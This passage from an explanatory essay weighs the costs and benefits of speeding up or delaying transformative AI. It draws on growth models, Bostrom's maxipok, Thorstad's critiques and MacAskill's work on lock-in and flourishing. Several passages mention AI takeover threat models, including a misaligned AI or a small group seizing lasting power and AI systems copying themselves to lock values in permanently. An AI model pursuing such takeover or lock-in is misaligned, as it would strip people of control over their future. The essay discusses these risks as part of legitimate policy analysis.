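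The high growth rate makes this less extreme than it sounds. At 30% growth, consumption increases eightfold in about seven years, so people who gave up 87.5% of their consumption would be about seven years behind where they could have been. But they would start on an eighth of today's consumption. If the risk were a 1% chance of immediate extinction and a further 1% chance of extinction after fifty years, the planner would still give up at least 12%.

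### When the planner would not build transformative AI

The planner can also refuse to build transformative AI and accept ordinary growth of 1.75% a year. That choice depends mostly on diminishing returns (γ), meaning how fast extra consumption loses value as people have more. The table shows the highest chance of immediate extinction the planner would accept, assuming a pure time preference of 3%.

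| Diminishing returns (γ) | AI raises growth to 5% | AI raises growth to 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.7% | 45% |
| 1.5 | 0.11% | 0.28% |
| 2 | 0.0005% | 0.001% |

Growiec and Prettner consider a γ above 1 realistic and use 1.5 in their main case. In that case, a planner facing certain but delayed extinction would go ahead with transformative AI only if extinction came at least 196 years after the takeover. They conclude that society should probably avoid transformative AI unless it is almost completely safe.

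The very low cutoffs depend on the level of consumption at which life is assumed to have no value. The results imply that today's consumption is about 47,000 times that level, which would put it at about a dollar a year. When γ is above 1, there is a limit to the welfare that consumption can provide, and people today would already have more than 99% of it, so growth could add almost nothing. If life had no value at $1,000 a year instead, the same calculation would raise the cutoff from 0.28% to about 9%.

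Growiec and Prettner also leave out the possibility that AI would extend people's lives. They acknowledge that lower mortality would favour taking the gamble, as it does in Jones's 2024 model of growth and extinction. This omission largely explains the contrast with Bostrom's go/no-go model, in which the benefit is extra years of life and the cutoff is 97%.

Their planner counts future generations as well as people alive today, since the calculation continues forever. But at a pure time preference of 3%, if welfare stays constant, welfare more than a century away carries only about 5% of the total weight. The high willingness to pay therefore depends little on the distant future, except where growth is fast.

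### Spending money and losing time

Someone who accepts Bostrom's case for an early launch can also accept the case for spending on safety, because many safety measures cost money without delaying AI. Both cases start from how much living people would gain by staying alive, so the greater the benefits of AI, the more it is worth spending to make the launch safe. If a successful launch would give people another 1,400 years of life, lowering the risk of failure by one percentage point would add 14 years to everyone's life expectancy.

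Delaying AI has a financial cost, and it also means that people die whom AI could have saved. If AI could prevent all deaths, a 0.1-percentage-point cut in extinction risk would make up for only about seven weeks' delay, counting lives as Barnett's examples do. A person could therefore support spending trillions of dollars on that cut but oppose waiting two months for it.

In practice, the distinction is less clear, because AI companies need the same chips for safety research as for everything else. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a company that uses 50% of its computing power to improve its AI, 5% for safety and 45% to serve customers. If extra safety research uses computing power meant for customers, customers lose services but new systems arrive on time. If it uses computing power meant for improving AI, progress slows down.

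In Gan's main scenario, taking the computing power from customers cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51%. Customers lose 11.5% of the services they would have received over 18 months. For the same loss of services, the best plan that also slows AI progress lowers the risk by less than one further percentage point. This suggests that a company could make AI considerably safer without delaying it, although the customers who lose services might include medical researchers. The figures come from a forecasting group's judgments about risk, and Gan doesn't present them as estimates of the real probability.

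### How much safety the money buys

Nobody has measured how much safety research lowers the risk of catastrophe. Shulman and Thornley assume that $400 billion would lower the total risk from AI, pandemics and nuclear war by at least 0.1 percentage points. In Jones's main case, the same reduction in AI risk alone would cost about a third of a year's GDP, or roughly $9 trillion. The two assumptions differ by a factor of more than 20, and the evidence doesn't show which is closer to the truth.

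If safety research is ineffective, people may after all have to choose between accepting more risk and delaying AI longer. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, considers a regulator who promises to keep the monthly risk below a fixed ceiling and to delay AI by no more than a year. Development would normally take 18 months, so the company building the AI has 30. In the main scenario, the company would need at least 17 months of safety research, using all its computing power, to make the final system safe enough. If the research were half as productive, it would need at least 34 months, and the regulator would have to break one of the promises.

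The risk figures are also uncertain. A 2023 survey of AI researchers found a median estimate of 5% and a mean of 16.2% for the chance that AI causes human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a mean of 50.5% among people at a Harvard event. Those people had chosen to attend, and they answered a slightly different question. Growiec and Prettner list estimates ranging from less than 0.01% to more than 95%, and describe their own values for the four probabilities as rough guesses.

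Shulman and Thornley reply that the case for caution often requires only that the risks exceed some low value. At $10 million per life, removing a 0.01% risk of death for 340 million people would still be worth $340 billion. That would justify a substantial safety budget if the money removed most of the risk, but it wouldn't justify spending the shares of national income that Jones discusses.

Pandemic prevention has firmer support than work on AI risk, which has no comparable historical record to draw on. Shulman and Thornley can justify pandemic prevention from the damage Covid-19 did and how often similar pandemics have occurred, without estimating the chance of a disaster that kills billions. They also spread risk evenly over a century, which may understate the danger from AI in the near future. Ord's figure for AI assumes a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2120, whereas the forecasts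 for transformative AI collected by Growiec and Prettner range from 2027 to 2047.

### What this reasoning leaves unprotected

Cost-benefit analysis supports reducing risk only until further safety costs more than it is worth to the people counted, even if the remaining risk is large. In Jones's main result, two-thirds of the original risk remains. A longtermist would want to reduce the risk further because it also threatens everyone who might live later.

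Shulman and Thornley count only deaths, and mainly those of Americans. They would therefore count no loss if AI systems took permanent control but kept people alive and comfortable. Deaths far in the future also count for little, because at a discount rate of 7%, preventing a death in fifty years is worth about a thirtieth as much as preventing one today.

Refuges, which would help a small group survive a catastrophe and rebuild civilisation, are another gap. They would save few people now alive, so they do badly in an ordinary cost-benefit test. Shulman and Thornley propose including what citizens would pay for moral reasons. If Americans would contribute an average of $5 a year, the government could spend $1.65 billion annually on refuges and similar projects.

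They think longtermists could persuade people to contribute more. In a survey by Schubert and colleagues, the share of participants who considered extinction uniquely bad rose from 23% to 50% when the researchers prompted them to think about long-term consequences. It reached 77% when the researchers also asked them to suppose that future life would be much better than life today. Even if longtermists succeeded, future generations would receive only as much protection as living people chose to fund.

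## The longtermist case for putting survival first

Longtermists who give future lives full weight put humanity's survival ahead of almost everything else, including the speed of progress. *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) makes the best-known argument for this priority, although it starts with what looks like an argument for faster progress.

### The cost of delay

Stars burn whether or not anyone uses their energy. An advanced civilisation could use that energy to support people, so any delay in settling other star systems means that fewer people ever live. Bostrom estimated this loss for the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own. He took it to contain about ten trillion (10¹³) stars. If each supported ten billion people, 10²³ people could live there at once. If they lived for about a century each, every second of delay would mean more than ten trillion fewer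 lives.

A higher estimate assumes that computers could run simulated human minds with experiences like ours. A computer powered by one star might perform 10⁴² operations per second, and a human brain performs perhaps 10¹⁷, so each star could power 10²⁵ minds. The supercluster would then support 10³⁸ lives per century, or roughly 10²⁹ per second.

On the total view, settling the supercluster one second earlier would create at least ten trillion extra lives. If those lives are worth living, hardly any ordinary charity could do as much good. It seems to follow that utilitarians should speed up technology as much as they can.

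### Why safety outweighs speed

Bostrom rejected that conclusion because humanity might die out before it settles other star systems. Galaxies last billions of years, but any delay people could realistically cause would last years or decades.

Suppose a successful future would last a billion years, with the same amount of value in each year. Raising the probability of survival by one percentage point then adds 1% of a billion years, or ten million years, in expectation. A one-year delay loses at most one year of value.

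The exact break-even point depends on the starting odds. If waiting D years raises the chance of survival from 80% to 81%, the delay breaks even when

0.81 × (1,000,000,000 − D) = 0.80 × 1,000,000,000

which gives a delay of about 12.3 million years. A one-year delay is therefore worthwhile if it raises the chance of survival by about one in a billion. By the simple count of living people used earlier, a year's delay has to lower the risk by about 0.8 percentage points, which is millions of times more.

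The ratio depends on how long humanity would last, but not on how many people the supercluster could hold, because a larger population makes survival and delay matter more in the same proportion. If the future were only a million years long, the typical lifespan of a species, raising the chance of survival by one percentage point would be worth about 10,000 years of delay. That is still far longer than any pause in AI development that governments might seriously consider.

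Bostrom concluded that for standard utilitarians, reducing existential risk should be "priority number one, two, three and four".

### Living people in Bostrom's 2003 and 2026 papers

In the 2003 paper, Bostrom reached a different conclusion for utilitarians who hold a person-affecting view. If nobody now alive will live long enough to benefit from space settlement, extinction would shorten each living person's life by an average of about 40 years. Bostrom considered this a disaster on roughly the scale of world poverty, hunger and disease. Preventing it would be very important, but other good causes could compete with it for priority.

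However, he thought it overconfident to give less than a 1% probability to breakthroughs, such as a way to stop ageing, that would let some people alive today survive until then. Those people might enjoy billions of years of experience with greatly expanded minds. Even a small chance of such a life could be enormously valuable, unless extra years and abilities quickly lose their value. But people alive today would benefit only if both they and humanity survived. A person-affecting utilitarian would therefore have to balance the risk of people dying of old age against the risk of a catastrophe that kills everyone, and would care more about speed than a total utilitarian would.

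Bostrom quantifies this balance in his 2026 paper, using 1,400-year lives instead of shares in a supercluster. Its focus on living people, which Häggström found so uncharacteristic, therefore has a precedent in the last part of *Astronomical Waste*. The two papers are consistent because the later one leaves out future generations. Bostrom originally planned to cover them too, but wrote that this part "might never get done".

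### Maxipok

Bostrom later turned the argument into a rule of thumb called maxipok, short for "maximise the probability of an OK outcome". *Beyond Existential Risk* explains that the rule is for people trying to do good impartially, and that an OK outcome is any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. The rule works best if possible futures are either very good or very bad, an assumption that Forethought's *Against Maxipok* disputes.

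Applied to AI, maxipok implies that long delays are worthwhile for small reductions in risk. Suppose a fifty-year pause would lower the total risk of existential catastrophe from 5% to 4.9%. If success would lead to a billion good years, the pause would add about a million years in expectation, far more than the fifty it would take.

The total risk includes other catastrophes that might happen during the wait, such as a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic. Suppose these add 0.1 percentage points of existential risk each year, a successful launch of superintelligence would end these other risks, and safety research removes a tenth of the remaining AI risk each year. Waiting then makes sense until the AI risk has fallen to about 1%, when another year would add as much risk as it removed. Starting from 20%, this takes just under thirty years. With the same starting risk and rate of safety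 progress, the best wait in Bostrom's basic model for living people is eight months.

Maxipok favours delay only when it lowers the overall risk, so it would reject even a short pause that made the risk higher. Bostrom warns that a pause could raise the risk by pushing AI development towards less scrupulous developers, or by allowing computing power to build up and then cause a sudden, more dangerous jump in capability.

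### The long-run value of faster progress

Advocates of faster AI sometimes argue that future generations would benefit too, because bringing progress forward would make every later year better. In *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, Ord tests this idea by drawing a curve of the value humanity produces each year. The area under the curve is the total value of the future. Advancing all progress by one year moves the curve one year to the left.

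The effect of advancing progress by a year depends on what ends human history. If the end date is fixed, perhaps because the sun burns out, humanity skips a year at today's level and gains a year at the final level. The benefit is the difference in value between those two years, however long the future lasts. But if progress itself leads to the end, for instance through a technology that destroys civilisation soon after its invention, the end also comes a year earlier, and humanity loses a year at today's level with nothing in return. In Forethought's *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024), Ord compares this to skipping a good early track on an album that keeps improving, so that the listener reaches the best songs sooner but hears one song fewer.

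Suppose humanity produces 1 unit of value a year today, soon rises to 10 units a year, and lasts a million years. Advancing progress by a year gains 9 units if humanity's end date stays fixed, but loses 1 unit if the end also comes a year earlier. Raising the chance of survival from 80% to 81% increases the expected value of the future by 1.25%, or 125,000 units.

Ord argues that faster progress has little long-run value unless it also changes something else, such as the level of risk or the values that guide society, but he does not conclude that progress is bad. Better defences against pandemics might make such a change even if faster progress in general would not.

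A 2020 growth model by Leopold Aschenbrenner gives one reason why faster economic growth might improve safety. Richer societies gain less from further consumption and have more to lose, so they may spend more on protection. Faster growth could therefore shorten a dangerous period, even if it raised the risk at first. The philosopher David Thorstad objects in *High risk, low reward* that the model treats consumption as the source of danger, whereas the main threats come from new technology. The model also assumes that societies spend the best possible amount on safety, which they have not done so far.

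### How much the argument needs the total view

Bostrom thought his argument would persuade many people who aren't utilitarians. They could accept it while also valuing friendship, beauty or noble character, as long as they believed that extra good lives keep adding value however many there are, and that later lives count as much as earlier ones. He added that both conditions could be relaxed somewhat.

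The average view can weaken the argument considerably. Suppose the roughly 100 billion people who have lived so far had an average welfare of 5. If a trillion future people have a welfare of 8, the average for all of history rises to 7.7. A second trillion would raise it only to 7.9, so the size of the future soon stops mattering much. Another version, which Ord includes among the views that fit his framework, averages welfare at each moment and then adds up the moments. On that version, a billion good years are worth a thousand times as much as a million, so the case for survival is not weakened.

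On a critical-level view, one percentage point of survival is still worth about ten million years of delay, as long as future lives are above the critical level. If that level is 3, a life with a welfare of 8 adds 5 units of value. This subtraction lowers the value of every year equally, so the ratio stays the same. But if future people had a welfare of only 2, each of them would make the outcome worse, and a longer future would be worse than a shorter one.

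Someone who fully accepts the asymmetry does not count the trillions of good lives as a reason to prevent extinction and needs other reasons, such as the interests of people alive today. Views that merely give more weight to suffering than to happiness can still support survival. If 99% of future lives had a welfare of 5 and 1% had a welfare of −5, the future would be good overall unless suffering counted at least 99 times as much as happiness.

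On a bounded view, total value has a ceiling. Suppose the future can be worth no more than a thousand centuries like this one. One percentage point of survival is then worth at most ten such centuries, which still justifies a long delay. But a one-in-a-million improvement is worth at most about five weeks, so bounded views give much less support to projects with a tiny chance of success. A bound also makes delay less harmful to future generations, because a civilisation that would get close to the ceiling anyway loses little by starting late.

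### Later catastrophes

Surviving this century leads to a billion-year future only if humanity also survives the next ten million centuries. Thorstad's *High risk, low reward* argues that this condition seriously weakens the longtermist case. Thorstad accepts the total view and expected-value reasoning for the sake of argument, so longtermists can't dismiss his objection as a disagreement about moral theory.

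His simplest model assumes that every century is equally valuable and carries the same risk of extinction, r. The expected future is (1 − r)/r centuries long. Humanity can expect four more centuries if the risk is 20% per century and 999 if it is 0.1%. Lowering this century's risk by one percentage point adds 0.01/r centuries to that expectation. At a risk of 20%, that is five years, compared with the ten million years in Bostrom's argument.

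In this model, reducing this century's risk by one percentage point is less valuable if the risk in every century is higher, because humanity would probably die out soon anyway. Even eliminating all of this century's risk is worth only one extra century.

Longtermists can reply that humanity is passing through a short "time of perils", after which the risk will fall. If the risk is 20% per century for two centuries and 0.1% afterwards, cutting this century's risk from 20% to 18% adds 16 centuries to humanity's expected survival. If the dangerous period lasts 20 centuries, the same cut adds only about 40 years. Thorstad compares this to a person with a 20% chance of dying each day. It makes sense for them to put a lot of effort into staying alive if the danger will last only a weekend, but if it will last a year, they will almost certainly die and would do better to enjoy the time left.

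Thorstad doubts that existential risk will fall far enough or soon enough. Settling other planets would protect humanity from asteroids, but Ord puts the existential risk from all natural causes over the next century at one in 10,000, compared with a total existential risk of one in six. A hostile superintelligence that controlled Earth could probably reach Mars too. Greater international unity might make governments care more about global risks, but Thorstad thinks they would value risk reduction at most about twenty times as much as they do now, far less than the argument needs.

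Thorstad leaves aside the possibility that AI itself could end the dangerous period, an omission that matters a great deal for AI strategy. Bostrom expects that an aligned superintelligence could help prevent wars and counter new bioweapons. If it did so permanently, launching it would be a single large danger followed by much greater safety, and Thorstad's objection would lose most of its force. If each new generation of AI brought fresh dangers, his constant-risk model would be more accurate.

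A longtermist can put survival first without being confident that the risk will fall. Suppose someone thinks there is a 1% chance that the risk will be 20% per century for two centuries and then fall to one in a million per century. Cutting this century's risk from 20% to 18% is then worth at least 160 centuries in expectation. However, nearly all of that value comes from a hypothesis they think is probably false.

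### Counting future lives

*Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad, 2023) examines a later calculation by Bostrom. If a billion people live on Earth at any given time for the next billion years, there will be about 10¹⁶ future lives. Bostrom inferred that reducing existential risk by a millionth of one percentage point would save 100 million lives in expectation.

The calculation works only if the reduction applies to the risk over the whole billion years. People today can affect mostly the risk in their own century and perhaps the next few. To have even a one in 100 million chance of lasting a billion years, humanity would need to keep the risk below about two in a million in every century. At a constant risk of 20% per century, the expected number of future lives falls from 10¹⁶ to four billion. Reducing only this century's risk by a millionth of a percentage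 point would then save about 50 lives.

Thorstad also thinks longtermists overestimate future populations. Birth rates are falling in most of the world, and the demographers Mike Geruso and Dean Spears calculate that if the global rate settles at 1.66 children per woman, at most 30 billion more people will ever be born. Raising the chance of survival by one percentage point would then save up to 300 million future lives in expectation, along with 82 million people alive today. About 63 million people die each year, so if AI could prevent every death, a simple count of lives would justify delaying it by roughly six years at most for that gain. Survival would remain a strong reason for caution, but it would no longer outweigh everything else.

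This projection assumes that family life continues much as it is. Advanced AI could change that by automating childcare or extending lives, though Thorstad notes that earlier labour-saving inventions didn't stop birth rates from falling. He also leaves out digital minds, which make up nearly all the lives in Bostrom's higher estimate.

### Whether anyone can predict the distant future

Barnett's doubts about long-range forecasts also count against putting survival first. He points out that people would never accept a catastrophic war just because someone had calculated that it would bring great benefits over the next billion years. He thinks supporters of delaying AI must show that the delay would have a permanent and predictable effect.

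Extinction is unusual because its effects don't fade. Ord explains that an existential catastrophe could happen in our own time, that humanity could not recover from it, and that people could act together to prevent it. Longtermists therefore need to predict only whether an action will prevent a disaster in the next few decades, not what people will do in a million years. One of Barnett's readers made the similar point that someone who has never seen a rainforest can't guess which animals live there but can be fairly sure that they eat and drink.

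Barnett told another reader that preventing an AI takeover now might only postpone the loss of human control, in which case it would extend human rule only briefly by astronomical standards. The reader replied that the long-run stakes disappear only if humans are certain to lose control eventually. If there were a 1% chance that avoiding a takeover now would lead to a billion years of human control, the expected gain would still be ten million years.

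The reply to Barnett works best for a catastrophe that leaves no successors. It is weaker for a takeover, since Barnett argues that AI systems would fill the universe anyway. It also doesn't establish that a particular pause would lower the risk. That question is about the next few years or decades, but experts disagree about those too.

### Tiny probabilities of vast value

Suppose a government can save a million people for certain, or fund a project with a one in 10¹⁵ chance of securing 10²³ future lives. The project would save 100 million lives in expectation, so a government that maximises expected lives saved would choose it, even though it will almost certainly achieve nothing. Philosophers call this way of deciding fanaticism, and many think a sensible theory should avoid it.

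The probability of an AI catastrophe is not tiny if the 2023 survey's median of 5% is anywhere near right, and a well-run pause might lower it by a whole percentage point. If humanity then had an even chance of lasting another 100,000 years, the pause would add 500 years to its expected future, without assuming that humanity settles a supercluster or relying on a one-in-a-trillion chance.

The charge has more force against small contributions. A single donor might lower the risk by only one in a billion. If people ignored every probability below one in a million, that donor would have no reason to give, although a thousand such donors together would reach the threshold. The result therefore depends on whether we count their donations separately or together. Ignoring small probabilities would also rule out some precautions that seem reasonable. Thorstad reports that Greaves and MacAskill estimate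 that early work on detecting dangerous asteroids cost 14 cents per life saved in expectation, even though a deadly impact was very unlikely.

Fanaticism is a more serious problem when the case for a policy depends mostly on the size of the future. Bostrom's higher estimate of 10³⁸ lives per century depends on simulated minds having experiences, on engineering that nobody has attempted, and on humanity surviving long enough to settle thousands of galaxies. A policy that looks worthwhile only if those lives count rests on all of these speculative assumptions.

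Greaves and MacAskill, in *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021), also distinguish the claim that far-future effects matter most to how good our options are from the claim that they matter most to what we ought to do. Someone could agree that a fifty-year pause would have the best expected outcome and still think it wrong to impose it on sick people who might otherwise live to see a cure.

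## The longtermist case for improving the future beyond survival

Longtermists who give future lives full weight can still reject maxipok, because one surviving civilisation might be much better than another. A trajectory change is a lasting change in how good the future is, given that humanity avoids existential catastrophe. In *Beyond Existential Risk*, William MacAskill and Guive Assadi argue that some trajectory changes are worth as much as reducing existential risk. If they are right, focusing only on survival can do harm.

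### Weighing survival against quality

MacAskill and Assadi imagine a future in which small terrorist groups have bioweapons that could kill everyone. A strong world government would reduce the risk of extinction from these weapons this century from 1% to 0%. But it would also reduce cultural and moral diversity and make authoritarian control permanent, so the future would be 5% less valuable at every later time.

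To compare the two effects, they split the value of an action into two parts. Let P₀ be the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe without the action, and K₀ the expected value of the future if humanity avoids it. P₁ and K₁ are the same quantities with the action. The action then adds

(P₁ − P₀) × K₀ + P₁ × (K₁ − K₀)

The part before the plus sign is the gain from better odds of survival, and the rest is the change in the quality of a surviving future. For the world government, P₀ is 0.99, P₁ is 1 and K₁ is 0.95 × K₀. The result is 0.01 × K₀ − 0.05 × K₀, a net loss of 4% of the value of a surviving future. If that future would have lasted a billion equally good years, the loss equals 40 million of them. The world government is still the better choice under maxipok, because only the odds of survival count.

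If the initial risk had been above 5%, the world government would have been the better choice. The result also depends on the damage being permanent. If society recovered after a thousand years, the lost quality would equal only fifty good years, while the gain in survival would be worth ten million good years.

### Dichotomy

Maxipok would be good advice if every surviving civilisation ended up about equally good. MacAskill and Assadi use "dichotomy" for the claim that almost all possible futures are either nearly worthless or nearly as good as possible, and that nothing we do could lead to a future in between. If this claim is true, we can improve the long-run future only by making a good outcome more likely.

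A permanent dictatorship seems to be a counterexample to dichotomy, because it could be wonderful, terrible or anything in between, depending on what the dictator wanted. MacAskill and Assadi nevertheless think there are interesting arguments for dichotomy and that the answer is not obvious.

### Convergence on good values

Bostrom suggested that many sufficiently good civilisations would gradually approach the best possible path. MacAskill and Assadi take this to mean that a civilisation good enough to achieve 1% of possible value would probably go on to achieve 90%. They compare such a civilisation to an object close enough to a planet for gravity to pull it in.

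One reason to expect convergence is that very rich people may run out of things to buy for themselves. Their utility might be the sum of two parts, one from spending on themselves, which has diminishing returns, and one from spending on moral causes, which does not. Someone who spends the first 100 units on themselves and gives the rest to moral causes would give away 90% of a fortune of 1,000 units and 99.99% of a fortune of a million. If future people are extremely rich, even those with only a weak wish to do good could therefore give most of their resources to moral causes.

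But some selfish wishes are also open-ended, such as the wish to live as long as possible or to collect star systems like stamps. Moral causes can also be misguided, and a rich civilisation might fill space with temples to a god that does not exist. A dictator could discover what is morally best and not care, or avoid moral arguments for fear of being persuaded. Wealth helps people act on their values, but it gives little assurance that those values are good.

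### A ceiling on value

If total value has a ceiling, a merely good future might be close to it. MacAskill and Assadi describe a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion people live happy, free and peaceful lives and nature has recovered. Few people would trade this for a gamble with a 0.1% chance of something even better and a 99.9% chance of painless extinction.

MacAskill takes this intuition seriously. In *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests* (Tremlett, 2025), a written discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, he considered a gamble with a 90% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of a utopia twenty times as large as an ordinary one. The expected size is twice that of the ordinary utopia, but he thought choosing the gamble would be problematic. He added that views on which extra value counts for less also have serious problems, and that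 he had no theory he was excited about.

A ceiling on value supports dichotomy only if it is low enough for most surviving civilisations to approach it, but high enough that the world isn't close to it already. Bounded views also make today's best choice depend on how much value exists elsewhere, including in ancient societies and alien civilisations. If a great deal exists elsewhere, anything humanity adds covers only a short stretch of the bounded value curve. That stretch is nearly straight, so someone with a bounded view would act almost as if there were no ceiling.

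The more serious difficulty is that suffering doesn't seem to have a matching limit. A future of extreme suffering seems about ten times worse if it contains ten times as many victims. MacAskill and Assadi estimate that there are about 10²² star systems within reach. If a utopia in one of them is close to the ceiling, a future that used all of them to produce suffering could be more than 10²² times as bad as the best future is good. Even a one in 10²² chance of it would then make humanity's survival bad in expectation. So a view that sets a low limit on how good the future can be, but no limit on how bad, could favour extinction, which is the opposite of what maxipok recommends.

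### A few uses of resources that are far better than the rest

Dichotomy could also be true if the best use of resources produced at least a thousand times as much value as almost any other likely use. A civilisation would then either put its resources to that use or achieve almost nothing by comparison. MacAskill and Assadi call the hypothetical product of this best use "valorium". If pleasure is the only good, valorium would be whatever produces the most pleasure per unit of energy.

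Some evidence suggests that experiences vary this much. Fyodor Dostoevsky wrote that a few seconds of the bliss he felt during epileptic episodes were worth ten years of life. In one survey, over half the respondents reported that their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense. Other evidence suggests a narrower range. People perceive light, sound and weight roughly on a logarithmic scale, so a large increase in the stimulus produces only a modest increase in the sensation. Pleasure may work the same way.

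MacAskill and Assadi also offer a choice between a guaranteed ten years in which every moment is as good as the best of your life, and a gamble with a 0.1% chance of ten years of the best possible experience and otherwise ten years of neutral experience. People who prefer the guarantee don't seem to believe that the best possible experience is a thousand times better than the best they have known, but they may be unable to imagine how good it could be. There was little evolutionary pressure for humans to feel extreme joy, since an animal can lose all its chances of reproducing within minutes but can't gain nearly as much in that time. Other kinds of mind might therefore be capable of far greater happiness than ours.

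MacAskill and Assadi are undecided about valorium, but they argue that it would not establish dichotomy, because different groups could control different parts of space. If one group controlled a quarter of all resources and used them in the best way, while everyone else produced almost nothing of value, the future would be worth about 25% of the best possible one. With an 80% chance of survival, raising that group's share by one percentage point would add 0.8 points to the expected value of the future, while raising the chance of survival by one point would add only 0.25 points.

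This is a strong objection if a few groups divide space and people today can affect their shares. If there were thousands of groups with different values, the average might be hard to shift, and survival would again be the main thing people could influence.

Uncertainty also counts against dichotomy. Someone who gives some weight to dichotomy and some to a smooth range of outcomes should expect a mixture of the two, which leaves room for intermediate improvements. This doesn't hold if the best futures are much better when dichotomy is true, because they would then dominate the average. MacAskill and Assadi doubt that anyone knows how to compare value across moral theories like this. Letting those futures dominate would also favour ever more extreme theories, since someone who gives extra weight to a theory with a thousandfold difference in value should give even more to one with a hundred-thousandfold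 difference.

### How AI could make choices permanent

Even if futures in which civilisation survives vary greatly in value, people today might have no lasting influence on which one occurs. Past empires, religions and constitutions have changed or disappeared. If only the end of civilisation would have lasting effects, longtermists should aim only to keep civilisation going. MacAskill and Assadi note that this would be an even narrower goal than maxipok. It would give longtermists little reason to work on AI alignment, because an AI that killed everyone could sustain a civilisation of its own.

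Some longtermists argue that this century may bring lock-in, in which values, institutions or a distribution of power become effectively permanent. One possible cause is artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that matches human ability in all areas. Human rulers die, and their successors often want different things, but an AI system could make exact copies of itself, store them in many places and check its current goals against its original ones. If people tasked such a system with enforcing a constitution, it might do so for as long as civilisation lasted.

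Settling space could have a similar effect. Attackers would have to cross enormous distances, and defenders could surround themselves with dust clouds or threaten to destroy whatever the attackers wanted. If these advantages let a group hold a star system against a much stronger enemy, the initial division of space might never change.

Events before AGI could also have permanent effects. A dictator who takes power for ten years might use that time to secure another twenty and then use AGI to stay in power indefinitely.

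MacAskill said in the symposium that lock-in this century is quite a bit more likely than extinction. Mogensen initially thought extinction was at least as likely, though he had not thought about it much. He worried that the effects of efforts to improve values and institutions would fade unless lock-in came soon. MacAskill put the chance of a point of no return this century for all intelligent life from Earth at only about 1–5%, so lock-in could be more likely than that and still be improbable.

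There is a stronger technical case that rules can be preserved than that their effects can be. Copies and backups could keep the text of a constitution unchanged for a million years, but someone would still have to apply it to situations its authors never imagined, and small differences in interpretation could add up.

### Surviving and flourishing

MacAskill argued in his 2025 essay series *Better Futures* that a surviving civilisation might achieve only a small part of what is possible, and he summarised the case in *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?* (MacAskill, 2025). His model multiplies the probability that humanity survives by the value of the future if it does, measured as a share of the value of the best feasible future. Survival here means avoiding any existential catastrophe, not only extinction.

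In MacAskill's example, the chance of survival is 80% and a surviving future achieves 10% of the possible value, so the expected value is 8% of the maximum. Guaranteeing survival would raise it to 10%, a gain of two percentage points. Making every surviving future as good as possible would raise it to 80%, a gain of 72 points. He concludes that the failure to flourish is a problem 36 times as large as the risk of not surviving.

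He compares today's rich countries to Cockaigne, the land of plenty in medieval myth. A medieval peasant might think we live there, yet our societies are far from perfect. A future that looks like a utopia to us could be just as far from perfect, perhaps because its people never notice a serious moral mistake they are making.

The factor of 36 depends heavily on the assumed 80% chance of survival. If the chance were only 10%, guaranteeing survival and perfecting the surviving futures would each add nine points. MacAskill accepts that his argument fails for people who think catastrophe is very likely. He cites two forecasts of the risk of extinction this century, about 4% from the prediction site Metaculus and 1% from a survey of forecasters with strong records. He also cites Ord's estimate of 16% for all existential risks. One reader called these estimates far too optimistic, because the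 people who have studied AI alignment longest tend to be the most worried. Another replied that worried people are more likely to enter the field.

The size of a problem is also a poor guide to how much people can do about it. In MacAskill's example, raising the future's quality by one percentage point is worth eight times as much as raising the chance of survival by one point. Working on quality is then better only if the same effort raises it by more than an eighth as many points, and nobody has measured how much effort changes either one.

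MacAskill expects people to do much more to ensure survival than to improve the future beyond it, since almost everyone wants to stay alive and few people worry about subtle moral errors thousands of years from now. He argues that the risk of extinction would be high only if many people failed badly at protecting their own interests. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied that people do this all the time when foresight is needed. He gave the example of ageing, which has killed nearly everyone who escaped other causes of death, though people spend more on local sports teams than on research to prevent it.

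### Priorities for AI

An aligned superintelligence might eventually give better advice on these questions than any human could. However, MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that people cannot leave every problem to future AI systems. Some decisions will come before a superintelligence exists to help with them, and a small group might use less advanced AI to seize power before then. Once a superintelligence did exist, the people who controlled it would decide which questions it worked on and whether to follow its advice.

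Deciding who holds power over AI is therefore a priority in its own right. MacAskill and Assadi want the institutions that govern AGI to share power, so that no single country or company dominates. Rule by a small group or by a misaligned AI could become permanent, though which would be worse is a separate question.

The values that developers give their models are another priority. The interview *Will MacAskill on why AI character matters even more than you think* presents the personality and dispositions of AI models as one of the most important and neglected influences on the future. If later systems inherit these dispositions, or if people rely on AI for moral and political advice, a company's training choices could affect much more than its users' experience.

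MacAskill and Assadi also want good rules for digital minds, meaning AI systems or simulated people that might have experiences, and for ownership of resources in space. Early laws on either could be hard to reverse. They suggest that major treaties should expire unless renewed, and that governments should temporarily ban claims to resources beyond Earth. Such measures would give people time for moral reflection, possibly with the help of AI, before one answer becomes permanent.

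These goals can conflict. One of MacAskill's readers pointed out that rights for digital beings might protect them from harm, but could also leave humans vastly outnumbered and powerless. Wrongly granting or wrongly denying these rights could have lasting effects.

The timing of AI development matters for the same reasons. MacAskill and Assadi mention international agreements and limits on computing power as ways to give humanity longer to deliberate. A delay could therefore be worthwhile even if it did not reduce the risk of catastrophe. If humanity has an 80% chance of surviving for a billion years, a delay that made that future 0.1% better would add expected value equivalent to 800,000 good years. But the extra time would have to lead to better decisions. A delay that let an authoritarian government catch up, or allowed democracies to weaken, could lead to worse ones, and MacAskill and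 Assadi accept that it might be better to make some irreversible decisions sooner.

Forethought proposes that longtermists should work on any event where people's decisions could change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1%. This would widen their agenda considerably. In *Effective altruism in the age of AGI*, MacAskill (2025) suggested that about 15% of people in the effective altruism movement should work mainly outside its established causes, rising to 30% or more over time. He listed AI-enabled coups, AI character and the rights of AI systems among the new areas. He acknowledged that few organisations in the new areas could employ people, much like in work on AI takeover in about 2014.

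### The case for keeping survival first

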